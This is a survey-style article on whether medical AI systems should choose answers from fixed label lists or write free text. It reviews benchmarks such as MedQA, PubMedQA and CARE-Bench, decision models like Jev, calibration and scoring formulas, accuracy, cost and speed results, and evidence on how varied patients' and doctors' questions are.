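# Fixed answer labels and free-text answers in medical question answering: safety and coverage

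## Two ways a medical model can answer a question

Medical question answering is the branch of natural language processing in which programs answer questions about symptoms, diagnoses, treatments or medical research findings. Most of these programs are now large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Doctors use them at work, and patients use them before seeing a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults reported using AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

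In fixed-label answering, a medical model selects its answer from a predefined list. In free-text answering, it writes the answer in its own words. The choice between them affects safety because it determines which mistakes are possible and how easily people can catch them. It also affects coverage, the range of real questions a system can answer correctly.

The list a model chooses from can be a label set, which stays the same for every case, like the urgency levels in an emergency department. It can also be a set of supplied options that changes with each question, as in a multiple-choice exam.

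### One case, three answers

In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old writes that pain began around the navel last night, has since moved to the lower right abdomen, and comes with nausea and a slight fever.

With a label set, the model might choose among four actions: ask for missing information, advise self-care or monitoring, advise a nonurgent appointment, or advise urgent care. If it returns "urgent care", the answer does not name a disease.

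With supplied options, the case becomes an exam question about the most likely diagnosis: (A) appendicitis, (B) kidney stone, (C) gastroenteritis, (D) Crohn's disease. The model answers A, which names a disease but gives no advice about what to do tonight, because the question was only about the diagnosis.

In free text, the model might write that appendicitis is a real possibility, that the patient should go to an emergency department now, and that the doctors there will need to know about any chance of pregnancy. This single reply gives a possible diagnosis, an instruction and information to help the patient prepare for the visit. The format would also allow the reply to include a wrong painkiller dose.

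Real replies mix messages this way. Hua and colleagues sent ChatGPT-5.5 a one-line message from a user who felt dizzy and wanted to know what to do. The reply contained advice to sit down and eat something, a long list of signs that warrant an emergency call, and, at the end, questions about the symptoms. Hua and colleagues judged that the questions were the right next step and that a dizzy reader would struggle to find them.

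### How each answer arises

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, describe how a language model can produce probabilities over a list. The program puts the case, the question and the answers into one prompt and gives each answer a letter. The model then computes a score for each letter at the position where its reply would begin. A function called the softmax turns the scores $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_K$ into probabilities:

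$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

The model generates no text, and the whole calculation takes one pass through the network. The temperature $T$ makes the probabilities sharper or flatter without changing their order.

Suppose the scores for A to D in the abdominal case are 2, 1, 0 and −1, with $T = 1$. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48, so the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The system returns A, the most probable answer. With $T = 2$, the same scores give 0.45, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10, so the system still returns A, but with a lower probability.

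These probabilities sum to one because the formula divides all the probability among the listed answers. Removing "kidney stone" while keeping the other three scores the same raises the probability of appendicitis from 0.64 to 0.84, although nothing about the patient has changed. An option's probability therefore always assumes that the answer is one of those listed. Decision models are products that provide this kind of output. They return a choice and a probability for each listed answer, and write no text. One of them, Jev, went into early access on 15 September 2026, according to *Jev in Medicine* (2026).

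A model writes free text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It predicts each token from the preceding context (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*). At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a marker that ends the reply.

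A model that writes free text also assigns probabilities, but to the next piece of text, not to the truth of the advice. "Go to the emergency department" and "You need to be seen in hospital tonight" give the same medical recommendation, but its probability is split between them because the wording differs. The program also often picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies. For this reason, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeated runs on each case.

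A model that generates text can still answer with a fixed label. Freyer and colleagues instructed their generative models to return only a single letter from A to D. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models wrote out four probabilities, which the researchers rescaled to sum to one. Those numbers are text the model generated about its own confidence, whereas the softmax above computes probabilities directly from the scores.

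Models do not always follow the instruction. While building a large suite of medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when told to answer concisely. Models were losing marks for correct answers in the wrong format, so the team had to write a grading function that accepts the letter, the answer text or both.

### Where the list comes in

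A fixed list of answers can be part of a model's training, its testing, or the product that a patient or doctor uses. People often fail to distinguish these cases when they argue about the two formats.

The list of allowed answers can be built into the network during training. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, added a final classification layer to BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical articles, to predict "yes", "no" or "maybe". Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, likewise trained several models of the same family as classifiers over the answer options. A model with three outputs cannot give a fourth answer until someone changes the final layer and trains it again.

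In testing, the list of possible answers is part of the exam, and examiners can add or remove it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put the same questions to the same models with and without options. Lee and colleagues added five options to diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that earlier researchers had used as open questions. The options were the correct diagnosis, wrong answers that GPT models had given and, where there were too few of these, diagnoses from other cases. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond MedQA*, note that some researchers also turn a numerical question, how many days a patient will spend in hospital, into a choice among ranges.

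A product has a fixed answer list if it limits the answers that can reach the user, regardless of how its model was tested. A triage tool with four possible outcomes has such a list, while a chatbot has none. A developer can train a model on ordinary text, test it on four-option questions and release it as a chatbot, where patients' questions come without the options that helped it in the exam. The complaint that multiple choice is unrealistic is fair when an exam stands in for a consultation, but it applies much less to a tool that sorts patients into four queues.

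The same cases can test both formats. In the original CARE-Bench experiments, models wrote free-text replies and a separate model sorted each reply into one of four labels, so the labels were used only for scoring. You et al. instead had models choose directly from the four labels. Both experiments produced "CARE-Bench scores", but the scores would describe quite different products.

### The test sets

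Six test sets supply much of the evidence, and four of them come with a list of answers.

MedQA is the most familiar example. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 English questions from real and mock US medical licensing exams, with 1,273 in the test set. They randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four options. Their best system in 2020 got 36.7% right, while the best configuration that Freyer and colleagues ran in October 2026 got 96.86%.

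MedMCQA contains 193,155 four-option questions across 21 subjects, taken from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and practice tests for those exams. The questions are short, about 13 tokens on average, and many depend on a single fact. The answers to the official test questions are not public, so Nananukul and Kejriwal sampled 1,000 of the validation questions.

PubMedQA consists of research questions such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. The model reads the abstract of a study, minus its conclusion, and answers yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 questions, half of which form the test set. The three possible answers are the same for every question, so they form a label set, whereas MedQA and MedMCQA supply options with each question.

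MedBullets is a smaller and newer dataset. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 308 exam-style clinical cases posted on a study website since April 2022. The cases come with expert explanations, in four-option and five-option versions. GPT-4 scored 66.2% on the four-option version, compared with 78.6% on MedQA.

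HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests free-text replies rather than choices from a fixed list. For each of its 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points that a grader uses to mark the reply. According to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a rubric has 11.4 criteria on average, covering what the reply should contain and what it should avoid.

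CARE-Bench tests triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care. Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and similar sources and split them into 1,059 stages, with the patient disclosing a little more at each one. The right answer at each stage is one of the four actions from the abdominal example. At 286 stages, it is to ask for more information.

### The scores

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. It needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. It also misleads when one answer is rare. In an example from McKinney and colleagues, a condition appears in 5% of patient notes, so a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

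Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving every label equal weight. For each label, precision ($P$) is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of questions with that correct label that the model answers correctly. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the labels. On PubMedQA, where 55.2% of the correct answers are "yes", a program that always answers "yes" has 55.2% accuracy. Its F1 is 0.71 for "yes" and zero for "no" and "maybe", so its macro-F1 is only 0.24.

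Neither of these uses the probabilities. The Brier score does: it is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Go back to the probabilities 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If A is right, the score for this question is

$$(0.64-1)^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.20.$$

If B is right, the score is about 1.00. A model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would score 0.75 whichever option is right, so the score penalizes confident errors more than an even spread of probability.

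You and colleagues use this version, which sums over all the labels. Freyer and colleagues use a binary version that scores only the chosen answer. It would give 0.13 if A is right and 0.41 if B is, so figures from the two studies are not comparable.

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. If it gives 100 answers at 0.90 and 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points at that level. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers commonly sort answers into ten confidence bands and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. For example, if a model gets 48 of 60 answers right at 0.90 and 24 of 40 right at 0.60, the gaps are 0.10 and zero, and the error is 0.06.

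A model can be well calibrated without using any information about the patient. One of the baselines in You and colleagues gave every patient the same four probabilities, based on how often each label occurred in the development data. Its calibration error was 0.009, far lower than Jev's 0.226, but it could not distinguish one patient from another. The Brier score is less prone to this problem because it reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

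### Where the two views part

Some people favour a fixed list because they think medicine should prefer answers that people can write, check and set thresholds for before the model is used with patients. Others favour free text because patients do not come with a list of possible answers. Qiao Jin, the first author of PubMedQA, wrote on a personal blog that "there are just no choices in real life".

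They disagree on five questions:

- Do scores on questions with options carry over to the same questions without them?
- Can anyone grade free text reliably enough to know how good it is?
- What happens when the right answer is missing from the list?
- Can a doctor or developer trust a model's stated confidence?
- Which errors does each format make, and which of them harm patients?

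## The case for a fixed list of answers

A fixed list lets people do much of the safety work before a model is used with patients. Clinicians can write every possible answer, check the wording and decide what should happen after each one. A triage tool with the four actions from the abdominal case cannot give a wrong painkiller dose, because none of its answers contains a dose. It can still choose the wrong action, but only in twelve ways, since each of the four possible right answers has three wrong alternatives. A developer can count how often each error happens and judge how much harm it would do.

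### What a list lets developers measure

A fixed list of answers makes scoring exact. Freyer and colleagues collected 68,742 results for their October 2026 comparison, and a program marked them by comparing each letter with the answer key. Anyone who repeats the marking will get the same accuracy.

A fixed list also lets researchers measure the error rate for each label, which can reveal problems that overall accuracy hides. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave Jev the 500 test questions from PubMedQA. It got 78.4% right, about the same as a single human annotator (78.0%). It correctly answered 85.1% of the "yes" questions and 84.0% of the "no" questions, but only 15 of the 55 "maybe" questions, because it usually gave a definite answer even when the evidence was inconclusive.

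With a probability for each label, a developer can also take into account that some errors are worse than others. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient needs urgent care, $C_m$ the harm of missing an emergency and $C_f$ the cost of an unnecessary visit. Sending the patient in is the better choice when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a wasted visit, the tool should send a patient to urgent care when the probability that they need it is above 0.05. Suppose a model assigns 0.80 to "nonurgent appointment" and 0.20 to "urgent care". The appointment is the most probable label, but the tool should send the patient to urgent care because 0.20 is above the threshold. This calculation depends on accurate probabilities, and a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

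The boldest claim for a fixed list is that it rules out invented answers. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, wrote that Jev, which Almeida's company TypeSafe sells, "can't hallucinate". Freyer and colleagues explain that this claim means only that the output is guaranteed to match the requested form. If a developer asks for a letter from A to D, the model will not return E or a paragraph. It can still choose appendicitis for a patient with a kidney stone, which is as false as the same claim in a chatbot's reply.

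The narrower guarantee is still useful to software developers. In tests by Freyer and colleagues, Jev needed no retries, while the generative model GLM-5 needed 319, and 11 of its answers were still cut off. But a decision model can fail to answer. OpenAI's needed 22 retries and refused two questions.

### From symptom checkers to decision models

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask about symptoms and return possible conditions, advice on how soon to seek care, or both. They used fixed lists long before large language models existed. In 2015, Semigran and colleagues audited 23 of them with standardized patient cases and found appropriate triage advice in 57% of evaluations. The advice was appropriate in 80% of evaluations for emergencies but only 33% for cases where self-care was enough, so the tools often recommended seeing a doctor unnecessarily.

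Classifiers built on pretrained language models, such as the PubMedQA team's version of BioBERT, came next. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* that each classifier handles a single task. A hospital that wanted urgency levels, diagnosis codes and drug allergy checks would need training data for each.

Decision models let the developer write the possible answers into each request, so the same model can sort patients by urgency in one call and check a prescription in the next. The list is still fixed from the patient's point of view, but the developer can change it in a few minutes without retraining the model.

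### How decision models work

Jev was the first decision model to attract wide attention. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), its maker, TypeSafe, dates from 2024, and Almeida had earlier helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. A request to Jev contains a "state", which is the text or data about the case, and one or more questions. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, describe three types of question:

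- **Choice** takes up to 255 options and returns the selected option, a probability for each one and a confidence value.
- **Noul** takes a yes/no question and returns the probability that the answer is yes. The name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for a yes/no event, as Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, explains.
- **Score** takes between 2 and 10 ordered levels, each with a description. It returns a probability for each level, a confidence value and a single score.

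For a Choice question with $K$ options, the confidence value rescales the highest probability, $p_{\max}$:

$$c = \frac{K\,p_{\max} - 1}{K - 1}$$

The confidence is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has a probability of 1. In the abdominal example, the top probability of 0.64 among four options gives a confidence of 0.52. A developer who sets a cut-off of 0.6 needs to know which number it applies to, because only the probability is above it.

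The score, $S = \sum_i i\,p_i$, is the average of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose level 0 is self-care, level 1 a nonurgent appointment and level 2 urgent care. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 give a score of 1.5. Probabilities of 0.25, 0 and 0.75 give the same score, although self-care has a much higher probability. Acting on the score alone would therefore be risky in triage. Because different distributions can produce the same score, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports the probabilities alongside it.

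Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel and independently. A developer can therefore split a difficult judgement into small questions and combine the answers with a written rule. Doctors already do this with clinical scores such as the Alvarado score for appendicitis, which adds points for pain that has moved to the lower right abdomen, nausea, fever and other findings. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho list splitting judgements this way as a possible advantage because people could check each step, but they tested Jev with only one question per case.

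TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Almeida contrasts it with training that rewards replies people prefer, and describes its goal as "epistemically honest probabilities". TypeSafe has not published the details of the method. In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) reports sending Jev 10,000 requests to work out roughly how it was built, and concludes that Jev reads probabilities directly from the internal representations of a pretrained language model.

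There is a standard way to reward honest probabilities, whether or not TypeSafe uses it. Suppose an answer is right with probability $r$ and the model states probability $q$. If training penalizes the squared error, the expected penalty is

$$r(1-q)^2 + (1-r)q^2 = (q-r)^2 + r(1-r),$$

which is lowest when $q = r$. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, a stated probability of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty has one of 0.30. A reward based only on whether the answer is right would not discourage the overstatement.

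Almeida's post also explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.80 and 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.95 would have this property but still be overconfident at both levels.

Competitors followed within weeks. OpenAI's version checks conditions, selects from fixed options and scores text or images against a rubric, according to its developer guide, *Decisions*. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced general availability on 22 October and said that the service runs up to ten times faster than the ordinary interface to the same model, GPT-6 Luna. The service costs 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with 4.2 cents for Jev, and neither charges for output (Willison, *Release*, 2026).

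Six of the 13 decision models that Freyer and colleagues tested have open weights, so anyone can download them. A hospital could run one on its own computers, which would keep patient records in-house and prevent the model from changing without notice.

Developers can also get the same kind of output from an ordinary language model by reading its probabilities for the answer letters, the method described earlier for MedJev. Deußer and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 37 mostly nonmedical datasets. Jev scored higher on 27 of them, but the confidence intervals overlapped on 16 of those 27.

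### Accuracy, cost and speed on exam questions

Freyer and colleagues ran the largest medical comparison of decision models with text-generating models. They gave all 1,273 MedQA test questions to 13 decision models and 15 generative configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. For each question, every model received the same text and four options, with no images, web search or other tools. The team retried failed requests up to ten times and counted any question still without a valid answer as wrong.

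The decision models got between 67.71% and 89.08% right, and the generative configurations between 78.32% and 96.86%. Of the 195 pairings of a decision model with a generative configuration, the generative one was significantly more accurate in 168 and the decision model in 14. Some of the results were:

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning | generative | 96.86% | $0.855 | 2.51 s |
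| Kimi K2.5, reasoning on | generative | 94.50% | $6.706 | 44.29 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | generative | 94.19% | $0.075 | 2.53 s |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 89.08% | $0.037 | 0.34 s |
| Jev 1.13 | decision | 88.30% | $0.026 | 0.33 s |
| Decider V1.1 27B | decision | 87.82% | $0.007 | 0.39 s |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off | generative | 85.00% | $0.131 | 1.68 s |
| Kev 4B | decision | 67.71% | $0.012 | 0.64 s |

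The cost argument is weaker than it looks because all of these prices are small next to the cost of a medical error, even though Jev costs about a thirtieth as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. For a million questions like these, GPT-6 Luna with low reasoning would cost about $75, and Luna Decisions about $37. For the extra $38 or so, GPT-6 Luna would give roughly 51,000 more correct answers, which is probably worth the money in almost any clinical use.

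Speed is a better argument. Jev and Luna Decisions answered in about a third of a second, while the GPT models that reasoned first took about two and a half seconds. That makes them seven or eight times as fast, well short of the 40 to 200 times that Almeida's post advertises, although Freyer and colleagues measured times through different providers and under varying loads. A patient waiting for advice would hardly notice the difference, but it could matter for a system that checks every prescription against a patient's record or every step that another AI system proposes, which are among the uses Freyer and colleagues suggest.

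### How much of the gap comes from reasoning

Both groups of models chose from the same four options on MedQA, so the fixed list did not cause the accuracy gap between them. Most of the generative models had the advantage of being able to write out their reasoning before choosing a letter. The generative models also differ from the decision models in size, training and medical knowledge.

The results for Kimi K2.5 come close to isolating the effect of reasoning. The model scored 94.50% with reasoning on and 85.00% with it off, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. The other two configurations without reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3.5, scored 83.82% and 78.32%. Five decision models scored higher than all three configurations without reasoning. When models already reasoned a little, more reasoning made no clear difference. Raising the effort setting changed accuracy by between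 −0.94 and 1.34 percentage points in the three models tested this way.

Du and colleagues removed the advantage altogether. They compared 23 models on 8,742 cases from 15 medical datasets, covering triage, clinical judgement, safety review and physiological measurements. The models included two versions of Jev, ten similar decision models, and 11 general-purpose or medical language models. The team wrote the opening words of each language model's reply so that the next token had to be an answer and no model could reason first. They then read off the probabilities of the options.

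Under these conditions, the gap between the best decision model and the best general-purpose model almost disappeared. D3-27B averaged 66.5% across the datasets, and Gemma4-31B averaged 66.3%. The two versions of Jev averaged 61.6% and 62.3%, and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 63.8%. Specialized medical training did not help much. The best of the three medical language models, Baichuan-M3-235B, averaged 56.3%.

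These results suggest that reasoning accounts for most of the gap, but Du and colleagues did not include any model from OpenAI or Anthropic, or Google's Gemini. *Jev in Medicine* did include a leading commercial model, GPT-6 Sol, and the results were different:

| Test | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (500 questions) | 78.4% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
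| MetaMedQA (1,373 exam questions) | 74.8% | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| DiagnosisArena (915 difficult cases) | 59.8% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (34 cases) | 61.8% | 76.5% | 82.4% |

On DiagnosisArena, GPT-6 Sol beat Jev by 22.6 points with reasoning and by 19.5 without. Reasoning therefore explains only about a seventh of that gap, and about a quarter of the gap on MetaMedQA. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho think the rest may come from greater medical knowledge or a better ability to combine the parts of a long case, but their design could not separate the two. DiagnosisArena's creators also removed cases that language models solved easily and based the wrong options on reasoning models' errors, which could have biased the comparison in favour of either model.

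The underlying model matters at least as much as whether it can reason before answering, though how much each matters depends on which models are compared. The cleanest test would use the same weights as a decision model, as a text generator without reasoning, and as a text generator with reasoning. GPT-6 Luna could allow this test because OpenAI sells it as both a decision model and a text generator, but Freyer and colleagues could not establish whether the two versions share weights.

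A developer can combine a fixed list with reasoning by having a generative model reason first and then return one of the listed answers. GPT-6.1 Sol did this for less than a tenth of a cent per question. The developer gives up some speed and the direct probabilities, but the user still sees only answers that someone wrote and checked in advance.

### Repeated runs and reordered options

Supporters of fixed lists also expect the same case to get the same answer every time. Freyer and colleagues ran each decision model three times on all the questions. The share of questions with the same answer in all three runs ranged from 92.30% for Solar Decide to 100% for four models, including Luna Decisions. For Jev, the share was 98.11%.

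The probabilities were less stable for some models. Jev returned the same four probabilities in every run for only 44.62% of the questions. The changes were small on average, about 0.015 for the chosen answer, but they can matter near a threshold. If a hospital accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.90 without review, the answer for the same patient could be accepted at 0.91 in one run and sent to a doctor at 0.89 in the next. The four models that gave the same answers in every run also returned identical probabilities each time.

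The study does not show that decision models are more repeatable than generative ones, because the team ran each generative configuration only once.

Du and colleagues used a harder test than repeating an identical request. They changed the form of each question while keeping its meaning. They replaced the letters with other labels, changed the order of the options, or asked about each option separately ("Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?") and took the one with the highest probability of "yes" as the answer. Jev's average accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point under each of the three changes. But reordering alone changed the answer in 6.3% of cases for one version of Jev and 6.5% for the other. Average accuracy stayed nearly the same because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

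*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) also found that substantially more of the initially correct answers were lost when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated with the options in the same order. Voting over several runs helped Jev only a little.

By this measure, Jev was still more consistent than most of the other models. Averaged over the three changes, its two versions switched answers in 6.2% and 5.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% for D3-27B, 7.4% for Gemma4-31B and 10.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. Three of the other decision models switched in more than 32%, so choosing from a list does not by itself make a model consistent.

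A triage tool would normally keep its labels in the same order, so patients would not see answers flip because the labels had been reordered. But the order is arbitrary. If a developer had listed "urgent care" first instead of last, some patients would have received different advice for no medical reason.

### Numerical data

Jev's clearest weakness in the tests by Du and colleagues was with measurements. On the datasets built from numerical features and readings over time, its two versions averaged 35.9% and 39.4%, compared with 58.1% for Gemma4-31B. On a dataset from cardiotocography, the monitoring of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions before birth, Jev got between 20.7% and 27.6% right, while always choosing the most common label would have got 53.5%. On VitalDB, which contains vital signs recorded during surgery, it got 51.2% right on a balanced set of cases, about as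 good as tossing a coin.

Accuracy overstates how well some of the other models did. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest Qwen model tested, averaged 53.4% accuracy on these datasets but only 33.8% macro-F1, which suggests that it mostly picked common labels. D3-27B had a similar problem, with 55.3% accuracy and 38.2% macro-F1. Jev's two versions had macro-F1 scores of 27.2% and 32.0%, while Qwen3.8-27B had the highest at 52.8%. Both decision models were therefore well behind the best general-purpose model, which also had to answer without reasoning first.

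It is less clear whether Jev struggles with all numbers or mainly with raw measurements. Deußer and colleagues found that it answered calculation-heavy questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more accurately than the other questions, but they could not rule out that it had memorized the answers. Jev got 16 of the 25 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases with laboratory tables right and 5 of the 9 without them, but these samples are too small to settle the question.

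TypeSafe advises developers to leave arithmetic to ordinary code. A program could, for example, turn a series of blood pressure readings into "falling quickly" before asking Jev what to do. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho suggest this kind of conversion for difficult cases, but have not tested it.

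## The case for free-text answers

A fixed list of answers helps a patient only if it includes the right one. Supporters of free text argue that, for much of medicine, nobody can write the right answers in advance, because developers do not know what patients will ask and many correct answers depend on details that emerge only in conversation. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiple-choice tests leave out how doctors often decide on the next step without all the information, change the plan as test results arrive, and explain it to the patient.

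### Answers that are hard to list

Some correct answers are conditional. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) includes a question template about whether a certain drug is safe with a certain medical condition, based on how people use Google's Gemini app. The correct answer might be "yes, at a lower dose, if your kidneys are working normally". A yes/no label would omit the dose and kidney requirements that keep the patient safe.

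Other answers have several parts. In *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?*, researchers in Rio de Janeiro sorted cardiologists' replies to primary care doctors into categories such as diagnosis, medication and further tests. They had to add a "multiple recommendations" category for replies that contained more than two.

Sometimes the right reply is a follow-up question, which a free-text answer can spell out. A fixed label set can include "ask for more information", as CARE-Bench's does, but that label does not specify what to ask. Someone still has to decide whether to ask a patient with abdominal pain about pregnancy, earlier operations or blood in the stool.

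Even a diagnosis can be hard to capture with a fixed list of answers. A doctor making a differential diagnosis lists the possible causes and then narrows them down. *MedGEN-Bench* (2025) objects that predefined options reduce this to ranking causes that someone else has already listed.

The full list of diagnoses is also very long. Xiao and colleagues count about 70,000 disease codes in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for records and billing. Jev allows at most 255 options per question, so two rounds, one to choose a group of codes and one to choose a code within it, would cover at most $255^2 = 65{,}025$ codes. A developer would need a third round. If each round is right 95% of the time when the earlier ones were right, the final code is right only $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time.

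A fixed list of answers grows quickly when it has to include treatments. Suppose a clinic prescribes 100 drugs, each at three doses. There are 300 ways to prescribe one drug, $\binom{100}{2}\times 3^2 = 44{,}550$ ways to prescribe two and $\binom{100}{3}\times 3^3 = 4{,}365{,}900$ ways to prescribe three. Clinicians could not check four million answers one by one, so the list would lose much of its safety benefit.

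A developer could instead ask a separate yes/no question about each drug and dose, which would cover every combination with 300 questions. But Jev answers the questions in a request independently, so it could approve two drugs that are safe alone but dangerous together. A check for interactions would help, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

If a fixed list of answers contains a right answer for 95% of visits, every answer on it is wrong for the other 5%, however accurate the model is. If $c$ is the share of visits the list covers and $a$ is the model's accuracy on those visits, the share of patients who get a right answer is $c \times a$. Out of 1,000 patients, a model with 90% accuracy on the covered visits would give 855 a right answer, and a perfect model would give 950. Adding "none of these" to the list could spare the other 50 a wrong answer, but they still wouldn't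 get a right one.

The 95% is invented, but *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* reports real data on something similar. It describes ten chatbots for patients with rheumatic diseases, each of which answers from a medical guideline. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the chatbots received 6,291 questions and replied to 263 of them (4.2%) that they could not answer. Rheumatologists found that the guidelines did cover 45 of the 263, which leaves 218 questions, or 3.5% of the total, outside the guidelines. The comparison is inexact because the chatbots write free text from a guideline instead of choosing from a list of answers. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out any question that a chatbot answered without support from its guideline.

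### What doctors and patients ask

Doctors' questions fall into a fairly small number of types. *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2000) uses 64 types to classify 1,396 questions from 152 primary care doctors in Iowa and Oregon. The most common were "What is the drug of choice for condition x?" (11%), "What is the cause of symptom x?" (8%) and "What test is indicated in situation x?" (8%). Only eight questions did not fit any type below the broadest level.

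Even a short list of question types can require a long list of answers. The drug of choice depends on the condition, and may change if the patient has a second one. Ely and colleagues note that reference works often explain how to treat heart failure, but not how to treat it in a patient who also has kidney failure. They wanted to organize questions by type because the number of individual questions is "infinite".

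Later studies also found that a minority of question types accounted for most questions, but some questions did not fit existing schemes. *Role of professional networks on social media in addressing clinical questions* covers 204 questions that family doctors in Australia and New Zealand asked colleagues online. About 14 of the 42 question types accounted for 81% of them. Pediatricians in *Information resource preferences by general pediatricians in office settings* identified two types of question that had no specific match in the existing taxonomy. Medical schools often teach doctors to frame a question in four parts: the patient or problem, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. In *PICO as a Knowledge Representation for Clinical Questions*, only two of 59 real questions from primary care contained all four.

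When doctors use chatbots, they ask for more than facts. Wu and colleagues built a website where clinicians enter their own questions and compare replies from two models. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences. About a third of the questions were about medical knowledge, the main subject of exam-style tests. Another third were about treatment, and a fifth were about specific cases. The rest included requests for patient explanations and for documents such as a template for an infertility workup. About 20% of the conversations went beyond one exchange. However, these clinicians were trying out chatbots, so they may have brought questions that suit a chatbot.

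Patients' requests are at least as varied. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. General health information made up 40.7%, personal symptoms 10.9% and questions about a condition and its care 8.0%. Another 9.8% were about medical paperwork, such as forms, letters and notes. Fixed labels can help someone choose which letter to send, but a system needs free text to write one about that person's illness.

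A list of request types can also miss many requests. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) worked with two clinicians on a taxonomy for 11,000 real health conversations. About 10% of the dataset still fell under "other health request", including questions about whether a treatment is legal in another country and how AI diagnosis works. In Ely and colleagues' study, only 0.6% was left over. The public may ask about a wider range of things than doctors do between appointments, though the two teams also built their taxonomies differently.

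The setting can narrow the range of patients' requests. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analyzes messages that patients sent to an AI system in connection with 956 clinic visits. Two-thirds of the messages were about symptoms, and 81.5% of the conversations were a single exchange. A fixed list of answers would probably cover more of these requests than of those sent to a general chatbot.

Free-text systems can reply to any question, but their replies are not necessarily safe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated about one in five as high-risk. The share was 8–12% for general health information but 33–48% for questions about symptoms, conditions and care. When the model's input also included what each user had revealed in earlier conversations,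 the overall share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. The model's ratings don't measure actual harm, but they suggest that ChatGPT often missed relevant personal details, even though using such details is supposed to be an advantage of free text.

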